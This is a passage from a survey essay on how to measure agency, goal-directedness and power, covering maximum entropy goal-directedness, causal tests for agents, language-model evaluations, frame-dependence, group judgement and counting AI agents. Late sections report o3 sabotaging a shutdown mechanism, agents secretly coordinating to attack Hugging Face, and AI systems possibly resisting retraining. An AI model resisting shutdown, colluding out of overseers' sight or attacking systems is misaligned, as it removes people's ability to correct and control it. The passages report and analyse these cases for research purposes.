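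The other experiment made the agent depart from its best move some of the time. At a rate of 10%, MEG was only 2.4 for the real reward, and the searched score was 26.1. At 50%, the two scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The 2.4 seems oddly low for an agent that makes the best move nine times out of ten. A plausible reason is that MEG's model of a competent agent makes dangerous mistakes much less often than harmless ones, whereas this agent was as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. If so, a system can have the goal and still score low because it errs in an unexpected way.

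A user of MEG must also choose which variables the goal may concern, and this choice can determine the score. If the goal may concern a policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can always credit it with wanting to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would give little insight. If the user leaves out the variable that the system's goal actually concerns, the score may be misleadingly low, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

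Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, which is easy in a simulated grid but not in an economy. The score reflects only the situations the system encounters, so two policies that differ in just the first move can end up in different parts of the grid and receive very different scores.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If an observer treats the rock's size as its "decision" and dry ground as its goal, the rock gets the highest possible maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). One can object that rocks don't choose their size, but this assumes we already know which things make choices, which is what the test was meant to determine.

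*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the rock example to criticise Orseau and colleagues' method, which also looks only at what a system does. It adds that the method is little use for a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal could describe the behaviour more briefly than stating the choice itself. The paper instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, and water would get past it.

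They work this out with another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares. This one can't see the cheese, which is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Getting the cheese is worth 1. The mouse should try to go right, because that gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting the cheese, compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left.

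The ordinary causal model has an arrow from the mouse's decision to its position, and another from its position to its utility. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of these three variables, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism variable is p for the position, q for the utility, and the mouse's policy for the decision. An intervention on an ordinary variable is a one-off event, such as someone picking up the mouse and putting it on the left. An intervention on a mechanism variable is a lasting change to the rules, which the mouse can learn about over repeated trials before it settles on a policy.

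Suppose an experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Trying to go right now gives a 0.30 chance of cheese and trying to go left gives 0.70, so a mouse that knows this will switch. It will also switch if q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, because the ice then usually carries it the opposite way. The policy therefore responds to both mechanisms. To find out why it responds, Kenton and colleagues cut some of the links:

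- If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. It cared about its position only as a means to cheese.
- If the mouse's decision no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to where the cheese is. It was adapting because of what its decision would bring about.
- Its response to q doesn't depend on anything further downstream, because the utility has no further effects in the model. So the cheese is what it wants for its own sake.

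Their algorithm uses a full set of such experiments to label the decisions and utilities and work out which belong to the same agent. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions. The most demanding are that every agent responds optimally to every change, which real mice and firms don't do, and that the experimenter can make any change the test needs and tell the agents about it. Without these assumptions, the algorithm may mislabel something as a decision.

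A thermostat does badly on this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error for reward. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but a policy that is frozen after training generally doesn't count.

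The tests conflict most sharply over the frozen policy. Orseau and colleagues point out that the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without searching ahead, and that "it wants to win" describes it very well. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, it probably isn't an agent, because it would keep trying to gain more territory even if the rules changed so that the smaller territory won. Both facts are useful for assessing influence, since the frozen network will reliably beat people at Go as it is, but its owner can defeat its purpose by changing the rules.

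### Language models that adapt within a conversation

The numbers that make up a language model are usually fixed after training too, but its behaviour can change a great deal depending on its input. If such a model controls the rewired heater and is told about the rewiring, it may well leave the heater off when the room is cold, which no thermostat could do.

Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on what one calls the model's policy. The overall rule that takes any text to a reply hasn't changed, since the news about the heater was just another input to it. But the way the model runs the heater for the rest of the conversation has changed. MacDermott and colleagues object more generally that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the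 version that has them.

Kenton and colleagues count human beings as agents because people usually adapt when someone informs them that their actions have new consequences, and they mention that language makes this easy. They don't treat a person as a fixed rule from everything they have ever experienced to what they do next, a possible description under which nobody would ever change their policy. By the same standard, a frozen language model should count as an agent with respect to the changes it can read about, or notice, and then respond to. *Agency* in this sense is about function, not experience. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency".

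The model might still be imitating people who adapt, without its reply depending on what the heater does. To help distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could repeat part of the mouse experiment by telling the model that its switch is disconnected and checking whether it still reverses its commands. The adaptation could also be shallow or short-lived. A model that handles the rewired heater perfectly may start the next conversation without anything it learned, unless someone has given it a way to keep notes. In their work on Mr Jones, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to how wide a range of changes. They put language models on the highest level of a scale taken from Dennett, that of agents which learn from others, partly because users can teach them things in a prompt. This classification is based on how the models adapt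 and doesn't measure how well they do it.

### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's 2020 proposal avoids the question of what the agent knows. As Kenton and colleagues report it, he calls something an optimising system if it predictably moves towards one of a few end states. A heated house fits this description because its temperature moves towards 20 degrees whether it starts at 5 or 30, even if someone briefly opens a door.

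The definition applies to the house as a whole and doesn't pick out an agent inside it. The thermostat is the obvious candidate, but the house also needs the heater to reach 20 degrees, and it would struggle without walls. A marble in a bowl also moves predictably to the bottom, but looking for an agent there seems misguided. Flint suggests a further property, *redirectability*, which roughly means that one can point the system at a different target, for example by turning the thermostat's dial. Kenton and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how this would identify a decision in a causal model, because intervening on almost any variable changes where the system ends up. For example, leaving a window open all winter changes the temperature the house settles at, but that doesn't make the window the agent.

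A bowl of a different shape holds a marble steadily in a different place, just as a house holds a new temperature steadily after someone turns the dial. That steadiness therefore does not seem to make the dial special, though Flint probably has something close to it in mind. His definition seems more useful for noticing that some part of the future is being steered than for identifying who is steering it. An economy in which prices kept returning to the same level would deserve attention even if nobody could name the firm or program responsible.

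### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. Most of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

MEG is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude the opposite, that without some qualification any agent is goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. In their example, the grid contains no cheese, so no way of moving is better than any other for getting it, and a mouse that wanders about looks the same as one pursuing the goal optimally. They mention the theorem that MEG is zero in such a case, but reply in a footnote that zero is also the maximum, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward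 the cheese. The behaviours are equal, but only because MEG is zero for all of them. By the same theorem, MEG is also zero for their cheese-craving stone, which can't move at all, and they accept that the theorem may answer that example. MEG is zero too for a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, provided that the utility function concerns only whether the mouse ends up there.

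A better objection is that a hungry mouse searching every corner of an empty grid does seem to be after cheese, yet its MEG with respect to getting cheese is zero. One could measure its goal-directedness toward something it can affect, such as which squares it has inspected. Kenton and colleagues' approach is more natural here. It would involve putting cheese in the grid, letting the mouse find out, and seeing whether it changes course.

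The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that particular piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, and whether obtaining cheese would include acquiring the legal rights to it. Both formal approaches can separate two goals when they predict different behaviour. In CliffWorld, for example, the narrower goal predicted the agent's path better than the official one. An experimenter could also test the mouse by swapping the cheddar for brie. But there is always another distinction that nobody has tested yet, so the definitions can narrow a goal down without any guarantee of fully specifying it. That is enough for some purposes, such as a grocer keeping mice out of a shop, but the finer details of a goal could matter a great deal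 if a system had the power to reshape everything around it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last case has two mice and one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so each has to reason about the other's reasoning. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese, A may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this mutual dependence creates a loop in the causal graph, and that MEG's formalism assumes a single agent in an otherwise random environment.

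The loop alone doesn't make the tests unusable. If the mice move simultaneously, neither can react to the other's actual move, so the loop runs between their policies. Kenton and colleagues explicitly allow loops among mechanism variables, and their algorithm can handle several agents. But it assumes that every agent responds perfectly to the others, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One can still compute MEG for mouse A by treating B's current policy as a fixed part of the environment, but the score becomes a poor guide once B changes its policy in response to A. This is the most important objection for comparing influence over the future, because the companies, governments and AI systems involved all adapt to one another.

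Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion still seems too strong. Even if a measurement depends on what someone chooses to measure, it can have a right answer once they have chosen. The 80% mouse has a MEG of 0.19 for cheese, whoever calculates it. Rajcic and Søgaard say they don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to state their assumptions and apply the measures only where these hold. They prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents.

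### Testing language models

Rajcic and Søgaard also complain that behavioural measures confuse wanting a goal with being able to reach it. A model that fails at a task may not be trying, or it may be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

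goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (capable − random)

"Actual" is the model's average performance, "random" is the performance of random choices, and "capable" is the best performance the model's abilities would allow. Suppose (with made-up figures) that a model has to build a tall tower, that random choices would give 15 cm, and that its abilities would allow 17 cm. If it builds 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model with poor abilities still scores 1 if it performs as well as they allow.

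Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen, so patience pays. There were four main tasks:

- *Information gathering*: build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
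- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: do the same but actually build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia turn up 20% of the time.
- *Combined*: plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate each model's capabilities, the researchers tested the component skills separately, such as estimating the height of a single block or thinking of as many arrangements as possible. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how an agent with exactly those skills would do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

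Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though the tasks were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was too small for Everitt and colleagues to be certain. Models often took too few measurements. Those that estimated a block's height reasonably well as a separate task did much worse when the estimate was one step in a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the model and not just of the tasks.

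The method's weak point is its estimate of a model's capabilities. It assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can do them all together, but combining skills may be a skill too. Someone who can juggle and can recite a poem may be trying hard and still fail to do both at once. All eight models tested are also old by now, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering because these often invented the environment's replies. The distinction between having a capability and using it is still useful. A model that could build the best tower but doesn't has unused power over the tower, and a change in its training or instructions might lead it to use that power.

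Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It chose good moves less often as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than to how particular grids looked.

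They also trained probes, small classifiers used to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability, because a wrong move may be right given a slightly wrong map. Rajcic and Søgaard had reported that probes couldn't tell which of two tasks a network had learned. But they trained up to 1,000 very simple networks and probed the networks' weights rather than their activity during a task, so the two findings are compatible.

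One of Arghal and colleagues' experiments comes close to Kenton and colleagues' test. They blocked the way to the goal with a locked door, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71% against 76%). The fall from 100% to 17% is what we would expect if the model fetches keys because they open doors. The remaining 17% is harder to classify. It could be a weak goal of collecting keys, or a habit left over from training on text in which keys usually open something. Rewarding the model for leaving keys alone might help to distinguish the two, since a habit should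 disappear more easily than a goal, but that prediction depends on how strong we assume the goal is.

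## Deciding where one agent ends and another begins

Every test so far has started with a system that somebody had already picked out, such as a mouse, a thermostat or a model in a maze. That choice can change the result. On Kenton and colleagues' test, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but it is part of one if we include the process that designed it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency has this problem, because an observer must make several choices before testing any system.

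They call the set of choices a *reference frame*. Their definition of agency, which they draw largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, has four conditions, and each needs a choice of its own:

- *Boundary*: The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. With a learning program, one could draw the boundary around the whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The program's best policy can differ between the two.
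- *Source of action*: A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall doesn't knock itself over when a wrecking ball hits it. But a causal model can show where an action starts only in terms of the variables it contains, and two plausible sets of variables can disagree about whether there is an agent at all.
- *Goal*: A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values all outcomes equally. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
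- *Adaptivity*: A program that goes left at a red light and right at a green one changes its output when its input changes. It also follows a single fixed rule. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count, as does the earlier question of whether a language model changes its policy during a conversation.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame, and they describe the choices involved as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

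"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because having to choose a boundary doesn't make all the choices equally good. Doctors have to choose the temperature that counts as a fever, and a threshold of 38 degrees is about as good as 37.9 but much better than 30.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) aims to remove the observer from the account of agency, because what counts as agency can otherwise vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. It aims instead to explain how an agent initiates its own actions. If such a theory succeeded, the source of an action would be a fact about the system, but someone would still have to decide whether that system was the cell, the animal or the herd.

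### Ranking frames by how well they predict

Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, suggest that one might select frames by their power to predict or explain, but leave open how well this would work. Consider two shops on the same street, each with a program that sets the price of milk to high or low every morning. Each price is high on half of days, with no pattern, but the two always match. An observer who treats the programs as separate and unrelated gives each day's pair of prices a probability of ¼, while one who treats them as a single agent gives it ½. After 30 days, the second observer has given the full sequence of prices a probability 2³⁰, or about a billion, times higher than the first.

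Matching prices at two shops don't prove that one agent sets both, since each shop's pricing program might be following the same wholesale price. An experimenter could learn more by intervening so that a price cut at one shop would raise that shop's profits but lower the other's by more. If that shop's program has this information and still doesn't cut its price, it is plausibly acting for both shops.

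Prediction won't always single out one frame. A description of every atom in the shops would in principle predict the prices best, so an observer has to choose how to trade accuracy against effort. The best boundary also depends on the question. Someone forecasting the price of milk on the street can treat the two programs as one agent, but someone forecasting which shop will close first probably can't. Still, once we fix the question and the amount of effort, some frames predict better than others, regardless of what the observer wants to be true.

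### Whether frames prevent comparison

A passenger who walks forward through a train at 5 km/h may be moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Speeds can still be compared if we state the frame of reference, and physics has a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another. Comparisons of agency must also state which boundary they use, but Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting between boundaries. A comparison made with one boundary therefore tells us little about the result with a different one until somebody works it out again.

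Given a causal model, where we draw the boundary around an agent affects which agent we credit with an influence, but not the size of that influence. For example, Mr Jones's sprinkler raises the chance of green grass by 25 percentage points whether or not we count the hose as part of Mr Jones.

The more serious danger is drawing the boundary differently on the two sides of a comparison. An analyst might count a manager together with her staff, her phone and her AI assistants, and compare her with a bare AI model that has no tools, so that the assistants' influence counts as human. Another analyst could put the same assistants on the AI side and report the opposite trend from the same events. It is better to apply one rule to both sides and then repeat the comparison with other plausible boundaries. If the human share of influence falls under all of them, that conclusion doesn't depend much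 on which boundary is used.

### Groups as agents

An agent's boundary can also go around several people, such as the members of a firm or a court. The standard theory requires an agent to have beliefs, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, show why a group's beliefs can't always be whatever most of its members believe. In their main example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and these two conditions together are enough.

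| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. If the court votes directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one, although most judges think there was a contract and most think he broke it. If it votes on those two premises instead and draws the conclusion that follows, he loses. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who called this the doctrinal paradox, point out that the outcome depends on which voting procedure the court chooses. List and Pettit call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*.

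A group's judgments can differ even more from those of its members. List and Pettit describe three workers who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. One doubts that the danger is serious, another that the guard would work, and the last that they can afford it, so all three oppose the plan. But a majority accepts each of these points, so if the company reasoned from the majority's views, it would adopt a plan that every member rejects. The problem also arises when either of two reasons would be enough. In a case from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, two of three appeal judges favour a retrial, one because of inadmissible evidence and the other because of a forced confession, yet a majority rejects each reason.

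List and Pettit prove that majority voting shares this weakness with every procedure that meets three conditions: it accepts any combination of rational individual views, gives every member equal weight, and treats every proposition by the same rule. No such procedure can always produce group judgements that are complete and consistent and that include everything that follows from them.

To prove this for the three judges, call the premises P and Q. Exactly two judges accept each of the propositions P, Q, and "not both P and Q". Since the procedure treats members and propositions equally, the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. It can't accept them all, because they can't all be true. If it rejects them all, it has rejected "not both P and Q", so to be complete it must accept "P and Q". But "P and Q" implies P, which the court has rejected.

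A group that wants consistent views therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Its members can talk until their opinions are similar enough to avoid the problem. It can let someone settle conflicts, as companies let their directors do, or it can vote on some propositions and deduce the others, as the court does when it reasons from premises. This need may arise only after a series of decisions. Suppose a party's members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority may oppose the spending cuts that these promises now require, and the party will have to overrule its members or break a promise.

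Pettit and others take such cases as a reason to credit some groups with minds of their own. An individualist can reply that the judges' votes and the voting rule fully explain the verdict, which leaves nothing for the court's mind to explain. Treating the court as an agent may even hide that a finding came from one judge's aims rather than from any belief of the court's. If Judge 1 cares most about the defendant going free, and knows that the court will reason from the premises, she can vote that the contract was invalid even though she believes it was valid. The court then finds that there was no contract, and the defendant goes free.

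*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* runs what it calls a first empirical test of the dilemma and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It suggests that we expect a different kind of rationality from individuals than from majority votes, and that the dilemma is therefore about how to design institutions, not whether group minds exist.

The individualist is right that the dilemma doesn't establish group minds. A spreadsheet could combine three votes by the court's rule, and nobody would say the spreadsheet has beliefs. But the argument from complete explanation would also rule out individual people as agents, since a person's nerve cells and their connections presumably explain what she does. The important difference is that judges, unlike nerve cells, have their own goals, and a group may stop behaving like a single agent when its members' goals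 conflict. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a group as an agent to the extent that it keeps pursuing the same ends when members disagree or leave. By this standard, a supermarket chain that keeps cutting costs under five successive managers is more of an agent than a court whose verdicts change with each new appointment.

### AI systems with several parts

It is harder to draw boundaries around AI systems, which have no bodies and can easily copy themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits her because her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission.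 The small models no longer exist, and nobody can identify the system that approved the plan. The assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen, and the small models might be agents or only parts of something larger.

Several things could count as the agent in a case like this. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and a *scaffold* is the software that connects a model to tools, memory and other models.

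| Candidate | What holds it together | A case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One set of trained numbers | Two instances bargain for opposite sides of a sale |
| Instance | One run, with its own instructions and history | Forty instances divide up a single task |
| Model with scaffold | A loop of plans, actions and results | The owner swaps in a different model, which plans differently |
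| Swarm of instances | Messages and a common task | Some members start pursuing something else |
| Firm running the system | Ownership, and the ability to switch the system off | The system does something the firm neither wanted nor noticed |

Sometimes no single part of a system has everything an agent needs. A written instruction may supply the goal, a model the plan, a search tool the facts and a web browser the means of acting. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* therefore looks for functional agency in the system as a whole. It defines this as the ability to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt in the way Kenton and colleagues require. The paper argues that fairly simple agents can together have more of these abilities than any of them has alone. As a position paper, it makes this claim plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. One could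 test the claim by changing the consequences of a swarm's actions and checking whether the swarm adjusts in ways its members can't manage separately.

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack Hugging Face*. One could count those involved as hundreds of agents, one collective, or one company.

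Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, so that AI systems belong to the same agent if they act together to pursue one coherent set of aims. They explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty does, and may hand Betty all her property to keep it out of the victims' reach. To deter this pair, the law has to punish both, which means treating them as one agent.

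This rule suits a comparison of control, because control depends on goals. But it is hard to apply, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. The words "act together" also matter, because it would be odd to call two strangers on different continents one agent if neither had heard of the other, even if both wanted only an end to malaria.

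Arbel and colleagues also propose using the law to create clearer boundaries, through an "algorithmic corporation" that people own and AI systems run. The company would hold its own money and computing power, and a system could act on its behalf only by presenting a secure digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect the systems in charge to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because others might waste or steal the assets. Companies that shared control with the wrong systems would tend to run out of resources, and the surviving companies would behave like coherent agents.

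This is plausible if AI systems have no other way to obtain computing power. But human firms have long faced similar pressures, and many survive with departments that work against each other. The twins' trick might also reappear if copies with the same goals ran two of these companies, one holding the assets and the other taking the legal risks.

### Copies and changes over time

Suppose a program's goal is for a certain charity to receive money. If someone copies the program, money raised by either one serves the goal of both. But if the original's goal is to be the one that raises the money, the copy is a competitor. Arbel and colleagues call this second kind of goal *indexical* and suggest that most human goals are like this. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Two identical programs might therefore be one agent or two, depending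 on their goals.

Where we draw the line between agents affects our predictions about whether an AI system will resist being switched off. If all the instances of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation does little harm to those goals, because the other instances can keep pursuing them. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tried to shut down several models. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

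Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the added message also makes the shutdown sound much more dramatic, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might respond to the drama. An equally dramatic message that mentioned a thousand backup copies would help distinguish these explanations.

The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its Claude models, the trained numbers that define them. Anthropic made the promise partly because models may act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that it can reassure an agent only if what Anthropic preserves shares that agent's goals. If those goals depend on the memory of a particular conversation, or on a swarm working together, keeping the weights may not preserve them.

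Two copies that start out identical may receive different instructions, remember different events and end up working against each other. Two separate systems can also merge by pooling their memories and adopting one plan. Researchers who compare agents over several years have to say when they counted them, because merging or splitting agents can change their measured shares of influence even if nothing else changes.

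Even an AI system that nobody copies may get new weights and instructions within months and new memories every day. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time until none of the originals is left. They hold that something remains the same agent over time through continuity in its pursuit of goals, and that it doesn't need physical continuity. They add that this doesn't settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

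It is hardest to tell where one agent ends and another begins when goals change. Suppose a woman leaves her fortune to a foundation for stray cats, and over fifty years the trustees gradually turn it into a foundation for retired racehorses. The foundation still exists and may be more influential than ever, but it no longer serves her goals, so whatever control she had through it has ended. Whether it is still the same agent is partly a matter of convention. One can track influence by following the organisation through these changes, but tracking control requires following the goals. A founder who foresaw such a change might write a stricter will, and an AI system that foresaw a change to its goals might resist retraining for much the same reason.

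### Influences that aren't agents

In Arbel and colleagues' proposal, competition would eliminate badly organised companies whether or not anyone wanted it to. Such a process can shape events without being an agent. Flint's definition of an optimising system already allows for steering that no agent carries out. This fits with a broader warning that people who study influence rely too heavily on the agent model, which divides the world into an agent with a fixed way of choosing and an environment that it observes and acts on. The model is often useful, but people who never use any other will find it hard to tell which features belong to the world and which belong to the model, and they may look for someone responsible for every trend. Engineers who think of people as such agents may also build AI systems that fit the model much better than people do.

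Suppose a town has ten bakers, all of whom would rather use butter. One of them is short of money and switches to a cheap substitute, which lets him lower his prices. The others have to switch too or lose their customers, and two years later nobody in town sells croissants made with butter. If any one of the other nine had kept using butter, she would have gone out of business, and the town would still have ended up without butter croissants. Given what the rest were doing, each of the nine had almost no influence over the outcome, even though each was an agent with goals. Dividing 100% of the influence among them would hide how little influence there was.

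The formal tools can handle this because they allow interventions on variables that aren't anyone's choice. For example, one could change how much customers care about price and see what happens to the croissants. A list of agents would leave out customers' price sensitivity, and the same kind of omission could matter for AI. If competition rewards whichever systems gather money and computing power fastest, those systems could come to shape a great many events without any developer intending it or any system planning it.

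The warning is hard to act on because it doesn't include a replacement for the agent model. Selection is the obvious replacement, but in markets it works largely through agents. The bakers changed their recipes within two years because they could see what was happening to their sales. If bakers never changed their recipes, selection could have worked only by bankrupting the ones who used butter. A forecaster who left agents out of the model would also struggle to predict whether the bakers would obey a ban on the substitute or buy it from the next town.

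## What power means in social and political theory

Once we have decided which agents to compare, we need to define power. American social scientists argued about what power means in the 1950s and 1960s, largely because they wanted to know who ran American cities. *Two Faces of Power*, published in 1962, observes that sociologists regularly found power concentrated in a few hands, while political scientists found it widely spread. Since the findings differed so consistently by discipline, the two groups were probably measuring different things.

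### Dahl's formula

Most later writers start from a definition by the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). In his view, A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do what B wouldn't have done anyway. The amount of power is

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A doesn't do w)

Dahl's example is a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays the same, so M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

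M can also be negative. Suppose a boy stays at home on Saturdays unless his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, in which case he always goes swimming. The father's M for keeping his son at home is then −1. Dahl doesn't require A to intend the effect, so M measures influence, much as 25 percentage points measured Mr Jones's influence over his grass. The father has influence over his son but not control, though he could gain control by noticing the pattern and not asking when he wants his son to stay.

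The figure for Mr Jones came from an intervention, but Dahl used ordinary conditional probabilities and deliberately avoided asking whether power is a kind of causation. He did require that A act before B responds and that there be some connection between them, but researchers can't always check this. When he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954, they had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they had to rely on the votes themselves. The simplest score for such data is the pass rate of the bills a senator voted for minus the pass rate of the bills he voted against.

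Dahl points out that a "chameleon" who guesses how the majority will vote and joins it gets the top score of 1, even if he influences nobody. The more complicated score that Dahl and his colleagues used has the same flaw. If the chameleon instead voted by tossing a coin, the Senate would pass much the same bills, but his score would fall to about zero.

Even with interventions, the formula deals with only one response at a time, and Dahl found no satisfactory way to combine the change in probability with the number of people affected and the range of things A can get them to do. For example, he could make ten students turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it impossible to say whether he or the police had more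 power unless a researcher had some reason to treat the two cases as comparable.

The formula also gives odd results when several people contribute to one outcome. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, considers two people who each do enough to change what a third person does. Suppose the student's parents promise him a car if he reads the book, and this alone would also raise the chance to 99%. Once either the threat or the promise is in place, the other adds nothing, so each scores 0, although together they raised the chance by 98 percentage points. The opposite happens when two neighbours lift a piano that neither could lift alone. If either stays at home the piano doesn't move, so each scores 1, and their scores add up to twice the whole effect.

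### Issues that never come to a vote

Political scientists who studied cities usually picked some important decisions and recorded who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, object that this overlooks *nondecision-making*, in which a community's values, rules and procedures keep awkward issues from coming up for decision. They cite a study of a small town called Springdale, where the school administrators kept quiet about their serious complaints. The town's dominant values were rural, few of its leaders were professionals, and by tradition it settled every issue unanimously. A researcher who recorded only who won each decision in Springdale would have found no conflict over the schools.

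This objection applies more to the research than to the formula. One could treat "the administrators complain" as B's response and ask how much the leaders' behaviour changes its probability. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) similarly argues that an analysis of decisions can provide everything the new concept demands. He adds that the concept fails to separate issues someone covertly suppresses from issues the general bias of the system keeps out.

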